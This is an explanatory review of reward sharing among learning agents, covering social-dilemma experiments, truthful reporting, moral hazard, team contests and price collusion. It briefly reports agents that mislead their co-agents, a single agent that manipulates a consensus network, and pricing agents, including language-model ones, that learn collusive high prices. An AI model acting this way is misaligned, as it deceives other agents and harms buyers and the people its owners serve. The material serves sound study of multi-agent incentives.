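| Training reward | Apples per step, both agents | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 |
| Team average | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 9 of 10 |

With the team average, one agent always did all the cleaning. The pair put nearly as much effort into cleaning the river as the pairs trained for altruism and fairness, but got far fewer apples. When Wei and colleagues varied the two settings separately, more altruism led to more cleaning, and more fairness led the agents to divide the work and the apples more evenly without changing the amount of cleaning.

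In Harvest, agents with the combined preference earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for the team average, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity aversion. These results come from a single random seed, shared by all methods, so the ranking could partly be chance. A preference for fairness could also help less here, since even selfish agents divided the apples almost equally.

These results differ on whether specialization helps. Willis and colleagues' successful group had one full-time cleaner and Xiang and colleagues' had three cleaners, whereas Wei and colleagues found that pairs did better when both agents cleaned. One cleaner may not be enough for a pair whose cleaning tool often fails, while a full-time cleaner in a group of seven can save everyone else the walk to the river. The benefit of specialization probably depends on the size of the group and the job, and its fairness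 depends on what the cleaner receives.

### When agents are unequal

Equality makes less sense as a target when agents have different opportunities. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give an example based on the original prisoners. Agent 2 has a previous conviction, which adds five years to any sentence. Payoffs are negative years in prison, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
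|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Agent 2 is worse off than agent 1 in every cell, even when it defects and agent 1 cooperates. Suppose agent 2 is averse to inequity as described in the first section, with a weight $\alpha$ on being behind. Whatever agent 1 does, defecting still saves agent 2 one year, and it also narrows the gap between them by three years. Agent 2 therefore gains $1 + 3\alpha$ from defecting instead of 1, so a preference meant to encourage cooperation makes defection more attractive.

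Demir and colleagues observed something similar in Harvest. Five of their ten agents received a reward of 0.5 for each apple, and the other five received 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents were penalized so heavily for receiving less than the others that they stopped moving, and the others took the remaining apples. With social value orientation and a target of 45°, the low-reward agents appeared to aim their beams at the high-reward ones, which removed them from the game for 25 steps and reduced the gap in rewards.

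They solved this by measuring how well each agent is doing on its own scale, from 0 for its lowest recent reward to 1 for its highest. In the example, both prisoners then score 0.67 when they cooperate, so neither is behind. They also gave some agents, such as those that received larger rewards in Harvest, a stronger social preference, and let each agent learn about others' rewards from the agents it could see. With these changes, the agents that received smaller rewards took part again and no longer singled out the rest. In Coins, a two-agent game in which picking up the other agent's coin reduces that agent's reward, the agents learned to collect only their own coins. Selfish agents took every coin and received an average reward of about zero.

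Demir and colleagues ran ten trials of each experiment, but they tested the three changes together, so it isn't clear how much each one helped. They also had to set the strength of each agent type's social preference in advance.

### How much sharing worked best

The studies use different formulas, but for most of them one can calculate the weight an agent put on each co-player's reward relative to its own. A weight of 0 means the agent is selfish, and a weight of 1 is equivalent to a team reward.

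| Experiment | Agents | Best or chosen weight on each co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues, Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.4 |
| Willis and colleagues, Clean Up | 7 | 0.5 |
| Ivanov and colleagues, Harvest | 5 | 1 |
| Ivanov and colleagues, Eldorado, actor-critic | 2 | 0.5 |
| Xu and colleagues, Clean Up, on logarithms | 7 | 0.7 |
| Wei and colleagues, Clean Up and Harvest, with fairness | 2 | 2.3 |

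The weights range from less than half to more than twice the agent's own, so a designer cannot expect a value from one experiment to be right for another. Group size, learning algorithm, training length and game rules all differ between the rows, and no experiment varied them one at a time. The evidence that some sharing helps is stronger. In Clean Up, sharing groups collected more than selfish ones in all three studies that included purely selfish agents. In Harvest, sharing clearly helped in the experiments by Willis and colleagues and by Ivanov and colleagues, but made little difference in Xiang and colleagues' short runs.

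Every Clean Up or Harvest comparison in this section used a small grid world with at most ten agents, and the researchers applied the sharing rule to all of them. Even when agents learned about others' rewards only from nearby agents, the information was correct. No agent could misreport its reward or withdraw after others had cooperated, and none came from a developer with other aims.

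## The conditions reward sharing needs, and where they fail

In these experiments, the designers could read every agent's reward, and all the rewards came in one unit, such as an apple. The simulator recorded the rewards accurately and left out no losses. One program set every agent's objective, and the group had the same members throughout. Outside a simulator, each of these six conditions can fail, and the damage depends on which one fails.

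### Rewards that someone can read

Agents that share rewards learn to ignore losses to anyone whose reward is left out. Suppose self-driving cars share rewards with each other but not with human drivers. A car that pushes into a gap saves two seconds and delays the human behind it by ten. No car's training reward includes that delay, so the cars learn to push in, however much they share among themselves.

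Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, give several reasons to doubt that agents will have access to each other's rewards. Designers may want to change one agent's reward function without affecting the rest of the system. If a delivery company doubles its penalty for lateness, every agent that shares rewards with its vehicles also starts learning from a different objective. A reward function may also be a trade secret or contain personal data that its designer is not allowed to share. Humans may also be present, and they cannot broadcast how rewarding each moment is for them. Vinitsky and colleagues propose learning instead from public signs of disapproval, which humans can give, for example by honking.

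Agents can sometimes estimate the team's average reward without revealing their own. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, analyse an algorithm in which every agent sees the full state and all actions, but only its own reward. Agent $i$ keeps an estimate $\bar{r}$ of the team average, which depends on parameters $\lambda_i$. At each step it corrects the estimate towards its own reward, then averages its parameters with those its neighbours send:

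$$\tilde{\lambda}_i = \lambda_i + \alpha\,\big(r_i - \bar{r}(\lambda_i)\big)\,\nabla\bar{r}(\lambda_i), \qquad \lambda_i \leftarrow \sum_j c_{ij}\,\tilde{\lambda}_j$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the correction and $c_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s message. If an action earns one agent 1 and another 3, the first agent lowers the common estimate and the second raises it, and with equal weights the estimate settles at 2. Each agent then improves its policy using this estimate. The method keeps rewards private, but it relies on every agent following the procedure.

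### A common scale

For an agent that learns only from its own reward, the unit is arbitrary, because multiplying all its rewards by ten does not change which behaviour is best for it. Once agents share rewards, the unit affects how much each agent's interests count. Suppose that in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1's designer records all of agent 1's rewards at ten times their size.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Actual rewards | Total as recorded |
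|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | 33 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4, 0 | 40 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0, 4 | 4 |
| Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 11 |

With a team reward, defecting is now dominant for agent 1 and cooperating is dominant for agent 2. The group learns to serve agent 1, and agent 2 gets nothing. The same would happen in Clean Up if one agent's apples counted ten times as much as the others'. Each of the other agents should then leave an apple whenever doing so gives the favoured agent more than a one-in-ten chance of eating it.

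In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold is a factor of three, where agent 1 gains as much by defecting as agent 2 loses. Willis and colleagues chose this factor for their Scaled-PD, the game with tripled rewards described earlier. There, transfers could leave the agents with 6 each, or with 8 and 4 if a "lawyer" distributed the surplus. But agent 1 could reasonably propose to defect while agent 2 cooperates, and to give agent 2 a quarter of the 12 it collects. They would end with 9 and 3, which preserves the original ratio, and the total would be lower only by the tiny amount that Willis and colleagues subtracted.

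The payoff table does not determine which division is fair. Agent 1 has some claim to the larger share if its owner really earns three times as much money, but not if its designer counted the same benefits in smaller units. Willis and colleagues therefore require a common currency that all players value equally. Money provides a common unit, but an extra dollar may matter much more to one owner than to another. Demir and colleagues instead measured each agent against its own lowest and highest recent rewards, which assumes that the distance from worst to best is equally important for everyone, even if one agent has far more money at stake than another.

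### Truthful reports

If no one can check the rewards, an owner can gain by misreporting them. Whether exaggerating or understating helps the owner depends on how the reports are used.

Suppose two owners agree to train their agents on the sum of the rewards they report, and no money changes hands. Owner 1 can then gain by exaggerating. If it reports ten times its true rewards, its agent learns to defect, the other learns to cooperate, and owner 1 gets 4 instead of 3. Owner 2 can restore cooperation by also multiplying its rewards by ten, but then either owner can gain by raising its multiplier above thirty.

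If the reports determine real payments, the owner gains by understating its reward. Suppose both agents cooperate, earn 3 each and owe each other 30% of their rewards. An honest owner pays 0.9, receives 0.9 and ends with 3. An owner that reports zero pays nothing, still receives 0.9 and ends with 3.9. This gain may not last if the other agent is still learning, because that agent no longer receives a share of the liar's reward and does better by defecting.

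Keeping rewards private through consensus doesn't remove the problem. Figura and colleagues prove that a single agent can control what the whole network learns by sending out its own estimates and ignoring everyone else's. Suppose an action earns four agents 1 each and the fifth −1. The agents learn the team average, 0.6, if all five follow the procedure. But if the fifth never averages in the others' messages, all five estimates converge to −1, and the other four learn to avoid an action that benefits them. This happens because the corrections towards each agent's own reward shrink as training goes on, while the averaging continues at full strength and pulls the other four towards the fifth agent's estimate, which depends only on its own reward. The proof assumes one such agent and simple linear estimates. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*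 (2021) sets out to find an algorithm that withstands such attacks.

An agent may also learn to mislead others even if its owner didn't intend it to. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers trained a group to cooperate, then replaced one member with an agent that learned only from its own reward. They expected this agent to learn to send false information about what it observes when rewards come from a limited pool.

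Economists have studied how to get truthful reports from people who could gain by lying. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a background paper for that year's economics prize, reviews the results. Suppose three owners can buy a cleaning robot for 9, and it is worth 5, 4 and 3 to them. Its total value of 12 exceeds the cost, so they should buy it. If they divide the cost in proportion to the values they report, and all report honestly, the first owner pays 3.75. If the first owner claims a value just above 2 and the others report honestly, they still buy the robot, but the first owner pays only about 2.

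The Clarke–Groves mechanism, from the early 1970s, removes this temptation. Each owner pays the cost minus the value that the *others* report:

| Owner | Value to it | Value the others report | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

An owner's report can affect whether the group buys the robot, but not what that owner pays if it does. Each owner's gain from the purchase also equals the group's surplus of 3, so each wants the robot exactly when the group should buy it. Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy. But the owners together pay only 3 for a robot that costs 9, so an outsider has to provide the other 6. Under other versions of the mechanism, the owners can pay more than the robot costs, and returning the excess to them would destroy their incentive to be honest. Reward transfers can't draw on outside money,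 because by definition they leave the total reward unchanged.

In 1979, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet found a mechanism that is efficient and balances the budget. Honesty is each participant's best choice on average, given what they expect of the others, but it is no longer guaranteed to be best whatever the others do. Some participants would rather stay out once they know their own values, so participation must be compulsory for the mechanism to work. If a project needs everyone's voluntary consent, the chance that a group funds it can fall towards zero as the group grows, even when all the members know it could make them all better off.

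The same difficulty can arise with only two parties. A seller values an object at $w$ and a buyer values it at $v$, each known only to its owner and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They should trade whenever $v$ exceeds $w$. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary mechanism can ensure this without outside money. Under the best possible mechanism, they trade only if $v$ exceeds $w$ by at least a quarter. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only about 16% of the possible gains.

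These results apply to information that only one side has. If both sides trust the same sensor or audited accounts, neither needs the other to report honestly.

### Private costs

Even a perfectly measured output can be the wrong thing to share if the effort behind it is private. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed this problem for groups of workers. Suppose two agents choose efforts $a_1$ and $a_2$. Their output is $a_1 + a_2$, and each agent bears a cost of $a_i^2/2$ that nobody else can see. The group's surplus is

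$$a_1 + a_2 - \frac{a_1^2}{2} - \frac{a_2^2}{2}$$

Another small unit of effort by agent $i$ adds 1 to output and costs $a_i$, so the surplus is greatest when both efforts are 1. If the agents split the output equally, agent $i$ instead maximizes

$$\frac{a_1 + a_2}{2} - \frac{a_i^2}{2}$$

Each agent receives only half of what its effort adds but bears the full cost, so it chooses an effort of 1/2, and the surplus is 3/4 instead of 1. The loss grows with the size of the group. With $n$ agents, each chooses an effort of $1/n$, so ten agents produce a surplus of 0.95 when 5 was possible.

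No other way of dividing the output solves this. At an effort of 1, an agent's last unit of effort costs as much as it adds to output, so the agent must receive all of the addition. Both agents would need all of it, but it can be paid out only once. This argument covers rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. The full proof, in Border's (2004) lecture notes on Holmstrom's result, *Moral hazard in teams*, also covers sudden cuts in pay. If one agent lowers its effort from 1 to 0.9, it saves 0.095 in effort costs and output drops by 0.1. Nobody can tell which agent did it, so to deter both, the rule must cut each agent's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.19 in total. But a rule that always pays out the whole output can cut total pay by only 0.1.

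The group can reach the efficient effort if it is willing to give up part of its output. Suppose each agent receives 0.9 if the output is at least 2 and nothing otherwise. When both agents work fully, each gains 0.4, and neither can do better by working less. An outside party must keep the remaining 0.2, or the whole output if it falls short of 2, because otherwise the agents would divide it between themselves. Holmstrom sees this as a new role for a firm's owner and a reason why firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships. One weakness of the arrangement is that an agent that expects the other to do nothing should also do nothing, because producing 2 alone would cost it 2 in effort and earn it only 0.9. Another is that the outside party profits if the team narrowly misses its target.

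A designer with a simulator doesn't need an outside party because it can share the costs as well as the output. Let each agent's own reward be its half of the output minus its cost. After reward exchange with a share $s$ kept, the agent still receives half of what its effort adds, but it bears only a fraction $s$ of the cost. It therefore chooses

$$a_i = \frac{1}{2s}$$

This gives the inefficient 1/2 when $s = 1$ and the efficient 1 with the team reward, $s = 1/2$. In Clean Up, an agent that cleans gives up the apples it could have picked in the meantime, and the rewards already reflect that loss. Outside a simulator, a company cannot meter a partner's lost opportunities or a person's fatigue the way it can meter its robots' electricity and wear.

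Later work found exceptions to Holmstrom's result. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that if agents dislike risk, some contracts that pay out the whole output can reach the efficient effort. The most widely effective is a "massacre" contract, which punishes all agents but one when output is low. *Joint Production in Teams* considers output with several measurable dimensions. Measuring them separately can help show who slacked, or at least who didn't. If each of $n$ agents chooses one kind of effort, an efficient contract that pays out the whole output generally exists when the number of dimensions exceeds $n/(n-1)$, so two agents need three dimensions and ten agents need only two.

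### Control over every learner

Sharing must also be mandatory for every agent whose cooperation the group needs. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) tested optional sharing. Two agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each received −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received −3. When the researchers forced the agents to split their rewards equally, both learned to cooperate.

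When each agent could choose at every step whether to share, and rewards were divided only if both agreed, both agents learned to defect. If its partner cooperates and offers to share, an agent gets −1 by cooperating and sharing, −1.5 by defecting and sharing, and 0 by defecting and refusing to share. An agent that intends to defect therefore does better by refusing. Cooperation emerged when agents could trade lasting shares in each other's rewards, a simple kind of contract that can replace central control.

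Controlling most of the learners may not be enough for reward sharing to work. In the congestion games described earlier, making only half of the drivers altruistic could leave traffic worse than if all were selfish. Kölle and colleagues used only two agents, so one refusal left no sharing. If one agent in a larger group refused, the rest could continue sharing, but the agent that refused would still benefit from their cooperation.

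### A known and stable group

A sharing rule needs a list of members, and the right share depends on how many there are. In the $n$-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator's benefit is divided among the others, two agents can each keep up to 3/4 of their rewards and still cooperate, while three can keep only up to 3/5. Two agents who agree to keep 70% each will therefore cooperate, but if a third joins on the same terms, each does better by defecting.

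A newcomer outside the agreement creates another problem, because it can benefit from the members' cooperation without contributing to it, while the members have no stake in its welfare. In Commons Harvest, sharing discourages an agent from stripping a patch because it would lose its share of what others could pick there later, but this doesn't deter an agent that is about to leave, since it wouldn't receive that share anyway.

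The list must also show who owns each agent. Suppose five agents each keep half of their reward and divide the rest equally among the other four, so each receives an eighth of every other member's reward. If one owner secretly enters a second agent, there are six members and each share falls to a tenth. That owner now collects two shares, or a fifth of everyone else's reward, even if the second agent does nothing.

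In a simulator, a group's membership rarely changes unless the designer changes it. Xiang and colleagues point out that real agents will meet humans and AI systems from outside the group they trained with.

### What is left to share after training

Reward sharing also needs a learning algorithm that responds to the reward. If the developer fixes an agent's weights (the numbers in its neural network that determine how it acts) before releasing it, the agent no longer learns from reward. Two such agents could send each other reward signals without any effect on their behaviour. They may still cooperate out of habits formed in training, but a new sharing rule can't change those habits.

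Reward sharing can have an effect after release if the agents continue to learn. Vinitsky and colleagues give several reasons why they might. An agent that learns on its own device can keep its experience off central servers, which helps with privacy. It also avoids a single point of failure and can keep learning without periodically synchronizing with a central model. But these advantages depend on having no central system, and reward sharing requires one. A developer that chose on-device learning for privacy would give up some of that privacy by publishing each agent's reward.

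The other possibility is real payments, which change what the agent's owner earns. The owner can respond by retraining the agent, changing its instructions or replacing it, so the incentive takes effect only as fast as the owner acts. An agent that plans towards a goal stated in its instructions could respond sooner, if the instructions also state what each outcome will pay. Either way, someone has to provide the money, and the problems with honesty and private costs return.

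### Four settings compared

The table applies the conditions to typical cases. Its entries are judgements, and the details of a particular system could change them.

| Condition | One city's traffic signals | One firm's warehouse robots | Cars from rival makers | Assistants for different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rewards | Yes, if the network can carry them | Yes | No | No |
| Common scale | Yes, such as vehicle delay | Yes, the firm's costs | Partly, travel time | No |
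| Truthful reports | Yes | Yes | Not assured | Not assured |
| All costs counted | Only those the city measures | Mostly | No | No |
| Control over all learners | Yes | Yes | Only within each maker's fleet | Not over users' objectives |
| Known, stable group | Yes | Yes | No | No |

According to Figura and colleagues, researchers have long proposed cooperative learning for applications such as traffic control and robotics. In a city, one authority can measure the queue at every junction and train all the signals to reduce total delay. However, Figura and colleagues warn that a central reward is often infeasible because it requires too much communication. The earlier calculation for 100,000 traffic lights also shows how slowly agents can learn from a citywide total. The city must also decide whose delay counts. If its sensors register only vehicles, the signals will learn to keep pedestrians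 waiting. No single authority controls all the signals if they belong to separate districts with their own aims. Vinitsky and colleagues cite neighbourhoods that redesign their roads so that driving apps send traffic through other neighbourhoods.

Warehouse robots owned by one firm come closest to the conditions of a simulator. The firm can convert late orders, electricity and wear into money, and it has no reason to misreport these amounts. It can also act as Holmstrom's owner, since the robots have no claim to the output. People who work among the robots are the main exception. They bear the effort of their own work, and the robots' rewards don't include it, so robots that share only those rewards may learn to save time by making the workers walk further.

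Cars from competing makers can fail all six conditions. Each company wants to carry its own passengers quickly, although the resulting congestion hurts all of them. Human drivers also use the same roads. Travel time offers a partial common scale, but a maker could exaggerate how much its passengers' time is worth. A company can still share rewards within its own fleet, which prevents its cars from obstructing one another but would not stop them from learning to obstruct cars outside the fleet.

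Assistants that act for different people may well share a developer, which could read the rewards it uses in training and give every assistant a team reward. But the assistants' users set the objectives, and their interests may conflict. Suppose one assistant sells an object for a user who values it at $w$, and another buys it for a user who values it at $v$. At a price of $p$, the seller gains $p - w$ and the buyer gains $v - p$. The sum is $v - w$ at any price, so two assistants with a team reward would complete every worthwhile trade but have no incentive to get either user a better price. The buyer's assistant might accept a price that leaves its user with almost no gain, and a user who noticed this would prefer an assistant that bargains.

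## Reward sharing between competitors

Most competition, like the bargaining between the two assistants, mixes shared and opposed interests. Reward exchange weakens the part of a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and does not change the part in which their interests are shared.

### Common and opposed interests

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, write each player's reward as the average of both rewards plus or minus half the difference between them. For player 1,

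$$r_1 = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{2} + \frac{r_1 - r_2}{2}$$

For the seller's assistant, the average is $(v-w)/2$, which doesn't depend on the price. The half-difference is $p - (v+w)/2$, the amount by which the price exceeds the midpoint between the two users' values.

Kalai and Kalai do not apply this split to reward exchange, but the result follows by substitution. If each player keeps a share $s$,

$$r_1' = s\,r_1 + (1-s)\,r_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{2} + (2s-1)\,\frac{r_1 - r_2}{2}$$

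Sharing leaves the average unchanged and multiplies the half-difference by $2s-1$. At $s = 3/4$, being ahead of the other player counts half as much toward a player's reward, and at $s = 1/2$ it doesn't count at all. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting lowers the average by 1 and raises the defector's half-difference by 2, which gives the same threshold of 3/4 as before.

Kalai and Kalai give the example of two rival hot-dog vendors. Every day, each vendor chooses between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1.

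| Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Profits | Average | Vendor 1's half-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 120, 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Airport | Beach | 240, 200 | 220 | 20 |
| Beach | Airport | 600, 80 | 340 | 260 |
| Beach | Beach | 300, 100 | 200 | 100 |

Without sharing, both go to the beach and earn $400 between them, although they could earn $680 if vendor 2 went to the airport. That move would raise the average by 140 but put vendor 2 a further 160 behind, so it would lose $20. With reward exchange, the move changes vendor 2's reward by $140 - 160(2s-1)$, which is positive once each vendor keeps less than 15/16 of its profit. If each keeps 90%, vendor 1 ends with $548 and vendor 2 with $132, and both are better off. So are the 80 customers at the airport, who previously had no hot dogs. (Kalai and Kalai use the split for a different purpose, to calculate a side payment between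 the two players.)

### Zero-sum games

Sharing leaves the players' average reward unchanged, and in a zero-sum game that average is always zero. With two players, reward exchange therefore just multiplies each player's reward, turning $r_1$ into $(2s-1)\,r_1$, where $s$ is the share each player keeps. If two chess programs learn from +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and each keeps three quarters of its reward, they learn from +0.5 and −0.5, and the best moves stay the same. At $s = 1/2$, every game gives both programs zero, so they have nothing to learn from. Below $1/2$, the rewards change sign and each program does best by losing.

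In a two-player zero-sum game, reward sharing doesn't add the noise that slows learning from a team reward. The other player's reward is the exact opposite of the learner's own, so sharing shrinks the signal and its fluctuations in the same proportion. The smaller scale can still matter in practice, because many algorithms add a fixed bonus for trying varied actions, and this bonus has more influence when rewards are smaller.

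The same derivation works with $n$ players. If $\bar{r}$ is the average of all their rewards, reward exchange gives

$$r_i' = \bar{r} + \frac{ns-1}{n-1}\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

With five players who each keep 60%, the factor is 1/2. It reaches zero at $s = 1/n$, where all players receive the same team reward. Kalai and Kalai (2011) note in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that the split into common and opposed parts holds for any number of players, although their method of valuing the opposed part works only for two.

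With three or more players, it also matters who shares with whom. Suppose players 1 and 2 in a three-player zero-sum game share their rewards fully and leave out player 3. Each then learns from $(r_1+r_2)/2$, which equals $-r_3/2$, so they no longer compete with each other and both gain from player 3's losses.

### Contests between teams

A contest between teams has this structure by design. When two teams of equal size play a zero-sum game, one can write a player's reward as its team's average $\bar{r}_T$ plus its own distance from that average:

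$$r_i = \bar{r}_T + (r_i - \bar{r}_T)$$

Sharing reward within a team reduces only the rivalry between teammates over credit or gold. In OpenAI's Dota 2 system, team spirit $\tau$ multiplied the difference between each hero's reward and the team average by $1-\tau$. It left the team average unchanged, and the teams still competed because one team's average was the negative of the other's. Sharing across teams would reduce that competition too, and a reward averaged over all ten heroes would be zero whatever they did.

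OpenAI subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so that the two teams had no interests in common. Without this step, both teams could have earned more by collecting gold and leaving each other alone.

The system learned mostly by self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. Self-play needs an opponent that tries to win. If the teams shared their rewards equally, neither would have a reason to resist the other, and a team trained this way would be unprepared for an opponent that resisted. Even without sharing, a team that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat older ones, so OpenAI had the system play about a fifth of its games against past versions. Reward doesn't measure progress in self-play, since two equally good copies average zero against each other at any level of skill, so developers have to test the system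 against fixed opponents.

### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

The hot-dog vendors could cooperate without harming their customers because their profit per customer was fixed. Sellers that can influence the price have another way to raise their joint profit. Suppose two sellers produce quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$ at no cost, and the market price is $12 - q_1 - q_2$. After reward exchange, seller 1 maximizes

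$$(12 - q_1 - q_2)\,\big(s\,q_1 + (1-s)\,q_2\big)$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with both sellers producing the same amount, gives

$$q = \frac{12s}{1+2s}$$

The table shows the results. Buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay.

| Share kept | Output of each seller | Price | Profit of each seller | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
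| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 3.86 | 4.29 | 16.5 | 29.8 | 62.8 |
| 0.75 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 17.3 | 25.9 | 60.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

For the sellers, this is a social dilemma like the others, and sharing resolves it. When they share profits fully, each earns 18 instead of 16. But buyers lose 14, while the sellers together gain only 4. The game's definition of social welfare includes only the sellers, so welfare rises from 32 to 36.

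Even a little reward sharing raises the price. When both sellers produce 4 units, a small increase in one seller's output barely changes its own profit but reduces the other's by 4 per extra unit. A seller that gives any weight to the other's profit will therefore produce less. The lower price that buyers get from competition depends on each seller ignoring the other's losses.

Software agents that set prices would face the same incentives. A developer who trained two sellers' agents on their combined profit and judged the training by the agents' reward would see an improvement.

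### Pooled profits and stakes in rivals

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a human version of this arrangement in *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), which concerned the only two daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona. Until 1940, the Star made about $26,000 a year and the Citizen lost about $24,000. They then set up a joint company to print, distribute and sell both papers, while each kept its own newsroom. The company set prices for both, pooled their profits and divided them in an agreed ratio. The papers and their owners also promised not to enter any competing business in the county.

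The two papers stopped competing commercially. Their combined pre-tax profits rose from $27,531 in 1940 to $1,727,217 in 1964, though the agreement can't account for the whole increase because Tucson also grew. The Supreme Court found all three parts of the agreement illegal. It held that pooling profits in an inflexible ratio "at least reduces incentives to compete" for readers and advertisers, which the calculation above also implies.

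The papers argued that the Citizen had been about to fail, which would have left no competition to protect. The Court replied that the Citizen's owners had never tried to sell it, and asked why the Star would have agreed to share its profits with a rival about to collapse. The Star's willingness to share is evidence that the Citizen was still a threat. The remedy allowed some joint operation, but the papers had to separate their ownership and remove the terms on prices, profits and competing businesses. In 1970, Congress passed the Newspaper Preservation Act, which exempts some such agreements from antitrust law when a newspaper is in financial trouble.

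The ban on dividing up a market could also apply to the hot-dog vendors. If they agreed who would sell at the beach and who would sell at the airport, they would serve more people than before, but they would still be rivals allocating customers between themselves.

Companies can also share profits by owning part of one another. Suppose two sellers' owners each run their own firm and hold a passive 10% stake in the other's. Each owner's income is then 90% of its own firm's profit and 10% of its rival's, the same as reward exchange with $s = 0.9$. In the example above, the price rises by about 7% even though neither owner controls the other's firm and they never discuss prices. American merger law can apply to such stakes, since Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which the Court quotes, covers buying "any part" of another company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially.

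*The Product Market Impact of Minority Stake Acquisitions* reports that prices and industry profits rose after companies bought minority stakes in rivals, especially where new competitors would have found it hard to enter. When companies announced such purchases, share prices rose for other firms in the industry and fell for their customers. If the stakes had mainly made the two companies more efficient, those other firms should have lost value. However, companies choose when to buy stakes, so part of the price rise could come from conditions that also made the purchase attractive.

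### Collusion without shared rewards

Sellers can reach the same high price without sharing any profit. Suppose the two sellers above meet every day and each follows a simple rule: produce 3 as long as the other does, and 4 forever after if it doesn't. A seller that breaks the rule does best by producing 4.5, which earns it 20.25 that day instead of 18. From then on it earns 16 a day. If it values tomorrow's profit at a fraction $\delta$ of today's, keeping to the rule pays when

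$$2.25 \le \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds for $\delta$ of at least 0.53. Each seller cares only about its own profit, and buyers are as badly off as under full sharing.

Learning algorithms can find collusive pricing strategies by themselves. In simulations that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, simple reinforcement learners that each maximized their own profit learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds in an unchanging market, too long for a real seller to wait, but a company could train its algorithm in a simulator first. In 2024, Sara Fish and colleagues reported that pricing agents built on language models also arrived at high prices without instructions to collude. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German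 petrol stations and found that, in places with two stations, margins rose when both appeared to have adopted pricing software but not when only one had.

Agreed sharing and learned collusion can lead to the same prices. Sharing changes each seller's objective, so it raises prices even if the sellers meet only once. Learned collusion leaves the objectives unchanged and depends on repeated dealings in which each seller can punish the other. One way to tell them apart is to see how a seller reacts when its rival suddenly produces 4.5. A seller that maximizes the combined profit should cut its own output to 1.5, which brings the total back to 6, while one that follows the punishment rule should raise its output to 4. A trained agent might do neither if it never met this situation in training, so the test is suggestive at best.

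The law also treats pooling profits differently from learning separately to keep prices high. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, and a contract to pool profits is one. If two algorithms learn separately to keep prices high, there may be no agreement to prohibit. Recent American rules mostly concern an intermediate case, in which competitors use the same pricing software. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing another business to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would stop RealPage from using competing landlords' private data when recommending rents, and would require any private data used to train its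 models to be at least a year old.

These measures concern shared software and shared data, whereas reward sharing gives agents a common objective. A supplier could train pricing agents on the combined profits of simulated sellers, using no client's private data, and then sell the agents to competitors. As with the agents trained to clean the river, their behaviour after release would not reveal the shared reward, so investigators would need the reward function used in training. Whether the clients had made an agreement in the legal sense could depend on what they knew about the shared reward.

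### Rivals that explore too much or too little

In some contests, the effort that rivals waste harms only the rivals themselves. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, model two foragers that start at a site yielding 1 per step. Unknown to them, a site $d$ steps away yields $R$, and the sites in between yield nothing. Each forager takes a random step with a fixed probability, called its exploration rate, and otherwise heads for the best site it has found. If both occupy the same site, each gets half of what it yields. The environment imposes this split, and each forager still cares only about what it collects itself.

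The table gives the results for $d = 4$ and $R = 2.1$, when the foragers look ahead about 5,000 steps.

| Exploration rates | Collected by the pair | Can either gain by changing its rate? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 5,000 | Only by a large change |
| 0.28 and 0.28 | 9,357 | No |
| 0.3 and 0 | 11,082 | No |

The pair does best when one explores and the other stays. The forager that stays collects the near reward whenever its rival is away, and the explorer has the distant site to itself. When both explore, they spend time walking across empty sites, leave the near reward uncollected and must split the distant one. Yet when foragers adjusted their rates in small steps, 83% of starting points led to both exploring.

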